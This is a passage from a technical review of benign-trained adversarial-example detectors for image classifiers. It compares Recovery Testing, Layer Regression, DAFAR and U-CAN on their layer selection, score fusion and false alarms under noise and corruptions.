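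Yun and colleagues add Logit-layer Testing, which checks how stable the prediction is when the image changes slightly. They learn a few image transformations, at most six, that change the hidden features of benign images as much as possible while leaving the predictions nearly the same. For each transformation $g$, the test computes two quantities:

- $\Delta z_g$ is the average squared change in the features across the chosen layers.
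- $\Delta \ell_g$ is the squared distance between the class probabilities for the transformed image and complete certainty in the original prediction.

With $H(p)$ as the entropy of the class probabilities for the untransformed image and $\eta$ as a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the score is

$$S_{LT} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Bigl[\log\bigl(H(p)\,\Delta \ell_g + \eta\bigr) - \log\bigl(\Delta z_g + \eta\bigr)\Bigr].$$

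The score is high when the network is uncertain and a modest change in the features disturbs the output. $\Delta \ell_g$ is at least 0.5 if a transformation changes the predicted class, and at most 0.0002 if the original class keeps a probability of 99%. This test measures instability and involves no reconstruction, so its results are not evidence for claim 4, that the abnormality produces a large reconstruction error.

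The combined detector first converts each score to its rank among benign scores and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. A score at the benign median becomes 0, and one at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. The fused score is the sum of the two squares:

$$S_{RLT} = \widetilde{S}_{RT}^{\,2} + \widetilde{S}_{LT}^{\,2}.$$

Squaring makes low values count as much as high ones. A recovery score at the 2.5th percentile becomes −1.96 and adds 3.84, the same as one at the 97.5th. The fused detector therefore also flags inputs whose recovery scores are unusually low. It can also flag an attack that makes the classifier extremely confident, because the low entropy can push the logit score below its benign range.

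Fusion can also miss inputs that Recovery Testing alone would flag. If the two scores are independent for benign inputs, the threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% is 5.99. An input with a median logit score is then flagged only if its recovery score is in the top or bottom 0.7% of benign values, whereas Recovery Testing alone would flag any input in the top 5%.

### Results for Recovery Testing

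The table gives the AUROC in percent for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, against attackers who do not know about the detector. The first two score columns come from Yun and colleagues' 2026 version and the last two from their 2025 version. The perturbation limit on the 0-to-255 colour scale was about 13 for FGSM, 5 for PGD and 8 for the other attacks.

| Attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | Fused | BEYOND |
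|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 | 99.85 | 98.89 |
| PGD | 96.89 | 98.61 | 99.37 | 99.28 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.90 | 97.08 | 99.91 | 99.20 |
| AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.99 | 99.16 |
| Square | 85.38 | 97.47 | 95.95 | 99.27 |

BEYOND was the strongest of the seven rival detectors in the 2025 comparison. It uses a large, separately trained network to measure how consistent an image's features are with those of slightly changed copies. The other six include LID and two detectors based on nearest neighbours. None of the seven is a hidden-layer autoencoder, so the comparison does not show whether predicting one layer from another works better than reconstructing each layer on its own.

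Recovery Testing scored far higher on PGD and Carlini-Wagner than the benign-only detector of Wójcik and colleagues did with a ResNet on the same dataset, but the networks, attack settings and benign inputs differ. Yun and colleagues did not test DeepFool, one of the two attacks that the single-layer detector often missed. They ran Carlini-Wagner with a fixed limit of 8, so the result may be a poor guide to how well the method detects the smallest changes that fool the network.

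On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, Recovery Testing scored 94.31% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 92.18% for Carlini-Wagner. Fusion raised the FGSM score to 97.60% but lowered the Carlini-Wagner score to 91.19%, below either test alone. BEYOND scored 97.59% for FGSM and 95.46% for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-100, fusion raised the average score for ResNet-18 from 95.67% to 98.17%, but Recovery Testing alone did about half a point better than fusion on two small networks, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2.

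The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was harder to protect. Yun and colleagues used 80 recovery networks to estimate summaries of its earlier layers from the output of its twelfth and last block. Together, these networks had about a third as many parameters as the transformer.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fused | 95.14 | 90.68 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 92.65 | 82.89 | 67.90 |
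| CIFAR-100 | Fused | 88.18 | 84.54 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 91.05 | 81.28 | 74.37 |

If benign and adversarial scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 84.54% would catch only about 42% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

The 2026 version also gives the share of attacked inputs that the fused detector flags at fixed FPRs, again for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 for every attack.

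| Attack | FPR 5% | FPR 10% | FPR 25% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.84 | 94.13 | 99.21 | 99.94 |
| PGD | 99.27 | 99.68 | 99.92 | 99.95 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 90.46 | 96.48 | 99.48 | 99.97 |
| AutoAttack | 88.86 | 89.90 | 91.88 | 93.87 |

The AutoAttack detection rates are incompatible with the reported AUROC of 99.99%. The detector misses 6% of these attacks even when it flags half of all benign inputs, and the four rates together imply an AUROC of at most 96.2%. The Carlini-Wagner rates imply at most 99.3%, not the reported 99.91%. The stated perturbation limit is the same in both experiments, so they must differ in some other way. The detection rates are a safer guide to practical performance than the AUROCs.

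The detection rates also include attacks that failed to fool the classifier. In this experiment, 25.75% of the FGSM images and 47.17% of the Carlini-Wagner images kept the correct label. At an FPR of 5%, about 7% of the successful Carlini-Wagner attacks got past the detector. AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, so the 11% of its images that went undetected were all successful attacks. At a stricter FPR of 1%, the detector flagged only 57.67% of the FGSM images.

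### Layer Regression

Mumcu and Yilmaz predict in the other direction, from earlier layers to a later one. They join parts of three earlier layers into one vector $v$ and train a network with two hidden layers to use $v$ to predict the feature vector just before the output. Training minimises the squared error on clean images, and the detector flags an input if its prediction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the clean training errors. For ResNet-50, $v$ contains 8,330 numbers from the 5th, 8th and 13th of 15 similar convolutional layers. The prediction takes about 0.4 milliseconds per image.

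They argue that a stable predictor gives almost the same output for a clean image and its altered copy, while the real late features move far apart. They conclude that the prediction error must be larger for the altered copy, relying on their theorem that adversarial changes grow through the network. But growth alone would not be enough even if the theorem held. If the clean prediction is off by 5 and an attack moves the late features by 2 towards that prediction, the error falls to 3. The movement has to be large compared with the clean error, as in the general condition above.

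Mumcu and Yilmaz chose to predict from intermediate layers as a compromise between accuracy and stability. The target layer is easy to predict from a nearby layer, but the attack has already disturbed that layer, so the estimate may shift along with the target. The attack changes a very early layer only a little, but a predictor that starts there has to approximate most of the network.

They tested six classifiers against seven attacks. The table shows the average AUROC for each classifier in percent. The last three classifiers are transformers.

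| Classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| ViT | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| DeiT | 99.6 | 92.5 |
| LeViT | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| All six | 98.2 | 97.0 |

The lowest score for any single combination was 84.6%, for ViT on CIFAR-100 under ANDA, an attack designed to transfer between networks. When Mumcu and Yilmaz varied the strength of BIM and PGD on two classifiers, the scores dropped slightly at the smallest limit and rose at larger ones. This is consistent with the detector depending on how far the late features move.

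The test sets favoured the detector. Like those of Wójcik and colleagues, they contained only adversarial images that fooled the classifier and benign images that it labelled correctly, which may inflate the scores. All seven attacks raise the classifier's loss while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit, and same-layer detectors also usually caught attacks of this kind. The tests did not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

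The rival defences were also weak. Five of the seven, including JPEG compression and random resizing, were not designed as detectors, so Mumcu and Yilmaz converted them by checking whether processing the image changed the prediction. This check gives only a yes or no, so each of the five has a single operating point instead of a full curve. The best rival, VLAD, uses CLIP, a separate model that relates images to text, and averaged 89.3% on ImageNet and 76.5% on CIFAR-100. None of the seven analyses the classifier's hidden layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of cross-layer prediction either.

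Smaller experiments suggest that the method also works on video and speech. It averaged 93% over two attacks on two video classifiers, compared with 91% for VLAD. It reached 99% on a speech recogniser attacked with FGSM, in a test with 500 sound clips.

### DAFAR

In DAFAR, Liu and colleagues attach a decoder $D$ to the classifier's own feature layers $E$ and train it to reconstruct the input image $x$ as $D(E(x))$. Because the decoder works from the classifier's features, an attack that moves them far enough to change the label may also make the reconstruction visibly different from the input. MagNet also compares an image with its reconstruction, but its autoencoder has a separate encoder, which an attack on the classifier may not disturb.

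The shared features do not guarantee a large error for altered images. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, the decoder receives 3,136 numbers for an image of 784 pixels, assuming the convolutions preserve the image size. The number of values is then not a bottleneck, and a sufficiently flexible decoder could restore altered images as well as clean ones. DAFAR works only if a decoder trained on clean images cannot do this.

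DAFAR can use the size of the error directly, but Liu and colleagues recommend a second autoencoder. They subtract the reconstruction from the input to get an error image, and train the second autoencoder on the error images of clean inputs. The second autoencoder's reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The detector can then respond to an unusual pattern of errors even when their total size is ordinary.

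If the score is below the threshold, DAFAR sends the reconstructed image to the classifier instead of the original. This step is meant for weak attacks, which barely change the deep features and leave the error small. The small changes that reconstruction introduces may be enough to undo such an attack. On clean MNIST images, this step lowered accuracy only from 99.14% to 99.04%.

On MNIST, the detector caught every FGSM image at every strength tested and flagged 0.16% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught every FGSM image at most strengths but fewer at very low ones, and flagged 3.49% of clean images. The reconstruction errors of clean and weakly attacked CIFAR-10 images overlapped, so no threshold on the error alone could separate them completely. Liu and colleagues also tested PGD, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA, which alters a few pixels. They did not report AUROCs, so their results are hard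 to compare with those of the other two detectors.

DAFAR compares its detector with MagNet, Feature Squeezing (which compares predictions before and after simplifying an image) and a classifier trained on labelled attacks. Its detector caught more FGSM images than each of the three, especially at low attack strengths. The comparison with MagNet is the closest to a direct test of cross-layer against same-layer reconstruction, but MagNet reconstructs pixels rather than hidden features.

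Liu and colleagues describe DAFAR as an addition that leaves the classifier unmodified, but they train the classifier and decoder together to minimise both classification error and reconstruction error. The classifier's features therefore have to keep enough detail to restore the image, which ordinary classifier training does not require. DAFAR's results may not carry over to an already trained classifier. Recovery Testing and Layer Regression avoid this problem because they leave the classifier fixed.

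## Which layers to use

No layer is best for every detector and every attack. A layer is useful when an attack raises its reconstruction error by much more than that error varies among benign inputs. For layer $k$, this ratio is

$$q_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_k \mid \text{attack}] - \mathbb{E}[e_k \mid \text{benign}]}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the benign errors. Suppose an attack raises the average error by 2 at an early layer where $\sigma_k$ is 4. Then $q_k$ is 0.5, and benign and attacked inputs overlap heavily. A rise of 6 at a later layer where $\sigma_k$ is 1.5 gives a ratio of 4, which usually separates them well.

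Depth affects both parts of the ratio. At an early layer, the perturbation has grown little, so the error rises only slightly. Early layers also hold the colour, texture and position of many small details, which a short code cannot store and a later layer may not preserve. The standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, for example, has 16,384 values per layer in its first stage but only 64 just before the class scores. Late features are fewer and more regular, and attacks usually move them further. But late features cluster by class, so an altered input can land in another class's normal cluster.

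### Neural collapse

Long training can make this clustering extreme. If training continues after the classifier labels all its training images correctly, the last-layer features of each class shrink towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly around their common centre. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is about $-0.11$ for ten classes. The weight vectors $w_c$ that produce the class scores line up with these means, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

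In a complete collapse, the features of ten classes occupy ten points, which span a flat nine-dimensional set. The shortest route from class $a$ to class $b$ follows $w_b - w_a$, which in this case points from the mean of class $a$ towards the mean of class $b$. This route stays in the flat set, so a PCA reconstructor that keeps all nine directions has zero error along all of it. A reconstructor that restores only the ten clusters would flag features that stop halfway, but not features that reach the mean of class $b$.

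Collapse can therefore make incomplete moves easier to detect and complete ones harder. The last-layer dimensions that Ansuini and colleagues measured suggest that real networks only approach full collapse, and test images usually scatter more than training images. An attacker who changes pixels also can't control the features exactly, so the features may leave the flat set on the way.

Collapse affects cross-layer detectors too. A fully collapsed last layer contains information only about the predicted class. A backward reconstructor therefore gives the same estimate of the early features for every image classified as a cat, and its error on benign inputs includes all the differences between those images. A forward reconstructor that predicts a collapsed layer only has to identify the class, so it becomes a second classifier, and the detector flags inputs that the two classifiers label differently.

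### The ablations side by side

Three groups varied the layers of their detectors or measured how much each layer contributed.

| Detector | What differed | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise autoencoders (Wójcik and colleagues) | importance of each layer to a trained classifier | two networks, three datasets, five attacks | an early block for FGSM, the last blocks for the other attacks |
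| Layer Regression (Mumcu and Yilmaz) | layers that supply the prediction | DeiT, CIFAR-100, two attacks | AUROC from 52.1% to 97.2% |
| Recovery Testing, fused with the logit test (Yun and colleagues) | first layer included | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, five attacks | average loss of 0.83 to 1.33 points against separately tuned layers |

Wójcik and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on labelled attacks. For each layer, they added up how much the forest relied on the reconstruction error and the latent norm. In their main text they say the layer after the first block was the most informative for FGSM, but in an appendix they say it was the one after the second. For the other attacks, the last two blocks mattered more. They explain that FGSM, unlike DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, pushes features off the normal manifold early.

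These importances are a weaker guide for a detector trained only on benign data. A random forest can use any consistent difference, including an unusually low error, and it can split importance between two layers that carry the same information. The signal also doesn't always grow steadily with depth. When Wójcik and colleagues strengthened the attacks on a single image, the error grew faster than the latent norm most clearly at layers 34 and 99 of a DenseNet, the second and last of the four layers they measured.

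Mumcu and Yilmaz found much larger differences when they changed the inputs to their regression network. They tested DeiT, a vision transformer, against PGD and PIF. PIF changes the image in patches so that the attack also works on other networks.

| Layers that supply the prediction | AUROC on PGD | AUROC on PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 69.7 | 74.4 |
| Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 86.7 | 97.2 |
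| Layers 8, 13 and 17 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| Last attention layer | 56.7 | 52.1 |

Mumcu and Yilmaz chose to predict from intermediate layers as a compromise between accuracy and stability, and the results are consistent with that choice. The detector does little better than chance when it predicts from the last attention layer.

The single layers may have scored low partly because they gave the regression network less information than the sets of three did. But that can't explain why layers 5 to 7 beat layers 8, 13 and 17 by 22.6 points on PIF, since the network received three layers in both cases. One likely reason is that training on clean images made the network rely mostly on layer 17, which was the best predictor of the three and probably the one the attack disturbed most.

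The best layers also depend on the dataset. Mumcu and Yilmaz used layers 8, 13 and 17 of DeiT for ImageNet. The average AUROC there was 99.6% over seven attacks. The next table lists their choices for all six classifiers, counting only layers of one type in each network.

| Classifier | Layers counted | Chosen for ImageNet | Chosen for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 5, 8, 13 | 5, 8, 13 |
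| Inception-v3 | 94 | 15, 25, 35 | 15, 25, 35 |
| VGG19 | 37 | 8, 13, 17 | 8, 13, 17 |
| ViT | 23 | 8, 13, 17 | 8, 13, 17 |
| DeiT | 24 | 8, 13, 17 | 5, 6, 7 |
| LeViT | 12 | 3, 5, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |

These choices don't suggest a general rule about depth. The deepest chosen layer is 37% of the way through the list for Inception-v3 and 87% for ResNet-50. The chosen layers tended to be earlier for CIFAR-100 than for ImageNet in DeiT, but later in LeViT.

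Where a perturbation grows fastest is not a dependable guide either. Yun and colleagues found that in two VGG networks on ImageNet, perturbations grew most between the input and the end of the first stage. Layer Regression still averaged 99.1% on ImageNet with VGG19 using layers 8, 13 and 17 of 37, which all come after that stage, so it did not need a source from before that growth.

### Why Recovery Testing is less sensitive

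Yun and colleagues varied the first layer their detector includes. They used the same starting layer for Recovery Testing and for the feature changes in the logit test, and compared the fused score with the fused score from the best separate starting layer for each test. The table shows how many percentage points of AUROC were lost with each shared starting layer.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 |
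|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| PGD | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 2.51 | 1.33 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| AutoAttack | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Square | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.83 |

Yun and colleagues divide ResNet-110 into 56 blocks and always predict from the last one. The starting block determines which targets go into the average. Starting at block 1 gives 55 targets, and starting at block 30 gives 26, all of which are among the 55. The six versions therefore use many of the same targets. In Layer Regression, choosing different layers changes the source of the prediction, and the sets {5, 6, 7} and {8, 13, 17} have no layer in common.

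Two other differences make the results look further apart. The fused detector scored close to 100% on most of these attacks, so no version could beat another by much. Its logit test also adds evidence from the output regardless of the starting layer. Yun and colleagues didn't vary the source of their predictions, so Recovery Testing might be as sensitive to that choice as Layer Regression is.

The averages are small, but the loss varied with the starting layer. Against PGD, the loss shrank from 3.45 points to 1.33 as the starting layer moved from 1 to 30. Against FGSM, it was smallest at layer 15 and largest at layer 30. This fits the finding that earlier layers help more against FGSM, although the differences are well under a point.

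### Choosing layers by class separation

In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) select layers without using any attacks. Their method, U-CAN, leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small auxiliary network to each candidate layer. This network reduces the layer's features to a low-dimensional unit vector $p_k$. Training on benign images with class labels moves $p_k$ towards the learned centre of its class and away from the other centres. It also adds a margin to the angle between $p_k$ and the correct centre, so the loss is low only when $p_k$ lies well inside its class's region.

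With $u_{k,c}$ as the unit vector for the centre of class $c$ and $y$ as the correct class, U-CAN scores a layer on benign validation images by the average of

$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(u_{k,y}^\top p_k - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne y} u_{k,c}^\top p_k\Bigr).$$

The method keeps the layers with the highest averages and passes their vectors to an existing detector. The best version uses Deep Neural Rejection, which attaches a classifier to each chosen layer and rejects inputs on which the layers are inconsistent. Mizrahi and colleagues report that it had the highest average F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, among the unsupervised detectors they compared. They tested three attacks on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, using images from CIFAR-10, a set of mammal photographs and six ImageNet classes.

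The score measures how well a layer separates classes, not how well it separates attacks from benign inputs. For ten balanced classes, the highest possible average is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{9}) \approx 0.56$, which fully collapsed features reach. The criterion therefore tends to favour layers in which a completed attack looks like an ordinary member of the wrong class.

A detector that looks for inconsistency avoids this problem only if it uses layers from both before and after the point where the features change class. In the VGG16 that Asadi and colleagues tested, most FGSM digits still had a nearest neighbour of the correct class at layer 4, but not at layer 13. If a developer chose only the deepest layers of such a network, the features at all of them might match the same wrong class.

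### Whether hidden layers are needed

The network computes every hidden feature from the image, so no hidden layer contains evidence of tampering that the image lacks. A hidden layer can make this evidence easier to measure by enlarging the effect of a perturbation or by discarding harmless variation. It can also discard the evidence, as when a layer that averages neighbouring values removes a fine checkerboard pattern that would be clear in pixel statistics.

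*FeatureLens* (2025) detects adversarial inputs from image statistics without using any hidden layer, so this kind of detector is a useful control. If it performs as well as a feature detector on the same attacks and images, the hidden layers are not improving detection. The result could depend on the attack, because FGSM changes most pixels by the maximum allowed amount, which leaves a texture across the image, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can make much smaller changes.

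None of the three ablations includes pixels as a candidate layer. Wójcik and colleagues set out to show that attacks diverge from normal data more clearly in hidden layers than in the original image, but their layer comparison shows only that some hidden layers are more informative than others. Testing the original claim would require one more autoencoder, trained on the images.

### Combining several layers

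Since attacks differ in where they raise the error, most detectors combine layers. Raw errors are hard to combine because their scales differ between layers. Suppose benign errors average 100 with a standard deviation of 10 at one layer, and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at another. An attack that raises the second error by 1, or ten standard deviations, raises the mean of the two errors by only 0.5. Ordinary variation in the first layer changes that mean by about 5. A developer can avoid this problem by subtracting each layer's benign mean and dividing by its benign standard deviation. Yun and colleagues normalise the total scores of their two tests, but not the errors of individual layers.

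Averaging the reconstruction errors across layers works best when an attack raises many of them slightly, while taking the maximum works best when it raises one a lot.

| Attack | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one layer by 4 standard deviations | 35% | 93% |
| Raises all ten layers by 1 standard deviation | 94% | 45% |

**Concentration weighting** is meant to use both signals. Yun and colleagues observed that benign inputs produce fairly even errors across layers, while several attacks produce one or a few peaks. Their plots show the errors after a softmax, which exaggerates such peaks. With errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the largest is 62.5% of the total, but its softmax share is about 95%. Recovery Testing multiplies the concentration of these shares by the logarithm of the mean error. The table gives the AUROC of each factor alone and of the full score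 for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| Score | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error only | 98.98 | 94.35 | 99.09 | 99.95 | 84.52 |
| Concentration only | 80.34 | 97.09 | 88.95 | 99.95 | 65.68 |
| Both | 99.93 | 96.89 | 99.90 | 99.99 | 85.38 |

Concentration detects PGD and AutoAttack well but does poorly on FGSM and Square, which probably raise the errors more evenly. The mean error is much more consistent across attacks. Combining the two improves on the mean alone for every attack, by at most 2.54 points.

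**Learned weights** can fit a particular attack closely. If the layers' scores are independent and have equal variance, the best linear weights are proportional to how much the attack raises each score. All the weight should then go on one layer if the attack affects only that layer, while the weights should be equal if it affects all ten equally. Weights learned from one attack can therefore be poor for another. This may help explain why training on FGSM lowered the single-layer detector's DeepFool score for ResNet on SVHN, since a classifier that learned to rely on the early layers would put its weight on the wrong layers for DeepFool.

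A developer with only benign data can learn how the layers' errors vary together. If two standardised errors have a correlation of 0.9, an input that scores 2 on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.2, while an input that scores 2 on one and 0 on the other has a distance of 21. The second input has a lower mean error, but its combination of errors is much rarer. The Isolation Forest that Wójcik and colleagues used can also respond to rare combinations. Neither method can identify from benign data which layers an attack will affect.

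### False alarms from several tests

A detector could also test each layer separately and flag an input if any test fires. This increases the number of false alarms. If ten tests each have an FPR of 1% and are independent, the chance that at least one flags a benign input is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} = 0.0956,$$

or about 9.6%. With 80 tests, one for each recovery network that Yun and colleagues fitted to a vision transformer, it would be 55%. Their detector avoids this because it merges the errors into one score before applying a threshold.

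Errors at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, so the true rate for ten tests is probably below 9.6%. It would be 1% if all ten fired on the same inputs, and it cannot exceed 10%, the sum of the separate rates. A developer who wants an overall rate of at most 1% can therefore set each test to 0.1%, but this may be stricter than necessary and requires more data. Under the threshold rule that Yun and colleagues use, a finite threshold at 0.1% needs at least 999 benign inputs, compared with 99 at 1%.

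A simpler method is to calculate the maximum standardised error for each benign calibration input and set one threshold on those maxima. This accounts for the correlations automatically, and the overall rate is correct as long as future benign inputs resemble the calibration set.

### How layer selection leaks attack knowledge

A detector trained only on benign inputs can still depend on known attacks through the choice of layers. If the developer tries several sets of layers on adversarial examples and keeps the set that detects them best, that choice depends on those attacks, so the detector is no longer fully benign-only.

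For Layer Regression, Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four sources on DeiT using PGD and PIF, and chose layers 5 to 7. They reported the winning scores, 86.7% and 97.2%, unchanged among their main results for CIFAR-100. If they had kept the layers they used for ImageNet, those two results would have been 75.1% and 74.6%.

Gaps this large can't be explained by luck in the choice of test images. The test included 8,667 benign images, so the sampling error of each score is well under one point if the number of adversarial images was similar. However, layers 5 to 7 may suit these attacks better than future ones. The same layers averaged 92.8% on the other five attacks in the main experiment, so the choice carried over well to those. But all five are of the same general kind as PGD and PIF, so it may not carry over to DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

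In this case, the leak affects the size of the method's advantage over other defences but doesn't overturn it. Even with layers 8, 13 and 17, the method beats the best rival defence, which scored 67.4% on PGD and 65.4% on PIF for the same images.

For Recovery Testing, Yun and colleagues don't explain how they found the best separate starting layers. If they used the test attacks to choose them, the starting-layer ablation suggests the benefit was small, about one point on average and at most 3.55 points for any attack. Wójcik and colleagues avoided this problem by placing an autoencoder at the end of each group of blocks, so their choice of layers depends only on the architecture.

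### Choosing layers without attacks

Choosing layers from benign data alone is hard because the obvious criteria tend to favour late layers, where classes are usually best separated. Late features are also often easier for a same-layer reconstructor to compress, and a forward predictor is most accurate when its source layer is close to its target. For Layer Regression on DeiT, choosing the most accurate predictor would probably have meant using the last attention layer, which had the lowest AUROC on both attacks.

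A developer can limit this bias by requiring every candidate set to cover a range of depths. The following procedure uses no attacks until the detector is complete.

1. List the candidate sets from the architecture alone, for example one layer from each stage. For forward prediction, fix a minimum distance between the source and the target.
2. Divide the benign data into separate parts for fitting the reconstructors, comparing the candidate sets, standardising the errors, setting the threshold and testing.
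3. Write down the selection criterion before calculating any scores. It could be the lowest prediction error on the comparison data, relative to the variance of the target. If there is no convincing criterion, keep all the candidate layers with equal weights.
4. Combine the standardised errors into one score and set a single threshold for the chosen FPR.
5. Freeze the detector, then generate the attacks and publish the results for every candidate set.

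Equal weights give up some accuracy against any particular attack, but the developer doesn't have to guess which layers the next one will affect. If the developer takes the minimum distance in the first step from a published ablation, that choice still depends on the attacks tested there, so the final test should include attacks of a different kind.

Some developers will still prefer to tune the layers on attacks. They can be open about this by naming the attacks they used and reporting results on other attacks separately. For example, a developer could choose the layers using FGSM and PGD, keep that choice fixed, and then test on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The results would show whether those layers still work against attacks that make only the smallest change needed to fool the model.

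## Ordinary inputs with high reconstruction error

The fifth claim in the argument for detection is that unusual benign inputs do not produce errors as large as attacks do. Training does not ensure this, because a reconstructor learns to restore common benign features, and at least four kinds of benign input can have uncommon ones.

- **Random noise**, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, moves an image mostly perpendicular to the manifold of clean images.
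- **Corruptions** such as blur, fog or pixelation change many pixels together and can produce features that clean images rarely have.
- **Inputs from outside the training distribution** show something that the training data do not contain, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.
- **Rare but valid examples** belong to the training distribution but seldom occur in it, such as an uncommon breed of dog.

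Rare examples can have a large error even if the training data include them, because training minimises the average error. Suppose one benign image in 1,000 has a value of 10 or −10 along some feature direction, and all the others have 0. The variance in that direction is only 0.1. If PCA can keep only one more direction, it will drop this one in favour of a direction with a variance of 0.5. Each rare image then has a squared error of at least 100, but the omission adds only 0.1 to the average.

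### Why benign data are not enough

If a foggy image and an attacked image both have an error of 5, no threshold can separate them. Using more numbers, such as the errors at several layers, helps only if the developer knows which patterns attacks produce. Let $p_b(z)$ be the probability density of benign features and $p_a(z)$ that of attacked ones. For any given false positive rate (FPR), the test that catches the most attacks flags the inputs with the highest ratio

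$$\frac{p_a(z)}{p_b(z)}.$$

Benign data contain no information about $p_a$, the density of features under attack. Suppose two feature vectors both have a benign density of 0.001, but their attack densities are 0.1 and 0.00001. The ratio of attack density to benign density is 100 for the first vector and 0.01 for the second, so only the first is good evidence of an attack. A model of benign features alone provides no basis for treating them differently. Some unfamiliar inputs also have small errors, because autoencoders reconstruct some outliers well.

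### Noisy images as a control

Some researchers count noisy images as normal when they test a detector. Wójcik and colleagues did this with a procedure from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The procedure makes a noisy copy of each test image and adds it to the normal inputs only if the classifier labels the copy correctly.

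Including noisy images among the normal inputs controls for detectors that respond to any fine-grained change in the pixels. A detector that separated attacks perfectly from clean images but only at chance level from noisy ones would have an AUROC of 75% if half of the normal images were noisy. The benign-only detector of Wójcik and colleagues scored 97.51% on BIM with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, which implies an AUROC of about 95% or more against the noisy images alone. Its score of 77.25% on PGD with a ResNet is compatible with near-chance performance against noise.

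The procedure does not control for blur, fog, unfamiliar objects or rare examples. It also leaves out noise that makes the classifier fail, so the scores do not show whether the detector can distinguish an attack from an accidental error.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of noise on the false positive rate (FPR). They set thresholds on clean CIFAR-10 images, added random noise to other benign images and kept only those whose predicted class stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of these noisy images that their fused detector flagged. The noise limits are on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

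| Noise limit | Target FPR 1% | Target FPR 5% | Target FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 4.46 | 8.04 |
| 32 | 12.38 | 17.51 | 22.16 |

The results for a limit of 8 support the fifth claim. Attacks with this limit usually set off this detector, but random noise with the same limit hardly changed its false positive rate at a target of 1% and slightly lowered it at targets of 5% and 10%. Removing the images with the least stable predictions may have caused the lower rates.

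At a limit of 32, noise raised the false alarm rate by 11 to 13 percentage points at all three targets. A stricter threshold does little to reduce this increase. Lowering the target from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the false alarms on clean images but less than a third of those on noisy ones.

### Corruptions and other shifts

Yun and colleagues also tested five benign changes to the whole population of images, again with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. They used 40,000 training images to fit the detector and another 5,000 to put its two scores on a common scale. They set the threshold on 5,000 test images and measured the FPR on the other 5,000. With a target FPR of 5%, the measured rate on clean images was 5.58%.

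| Benign change | FPR with the clean threshold | FPR with a threshold from changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The detector tolerated the brightness, contrast and blur changes but flagged more than three quarters of the pixelated images. These figures are for the fused score, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from the reconstruction error and how much from the test of output stability.

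Setting a new threshold on changed images restored the FPR in every case. It may also let more attacks through, but Yun and colleagues give no detection rates at the new thresholds. If benign and attack scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the detector catches 95% of attacks at the clean threshold, then a threshold high enough to lower the FPR on pixelated images from 78.78% to 5% would catch only about 21% of attacks that score the same as attacks on clean images. It would catch more if attacks on pixelated images scored higher.

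Yun and colleagues measured a similar drop in detection in their experiment that combined the largest amplification with output instability. The combined score detected 96.12% of attacks when they set a 5% threshold on cropped images alone, but 88.41% when they used crops, flips and noise together. Tolerating more kinds of benign change therefore lowered detection by almost 8 percentage points.

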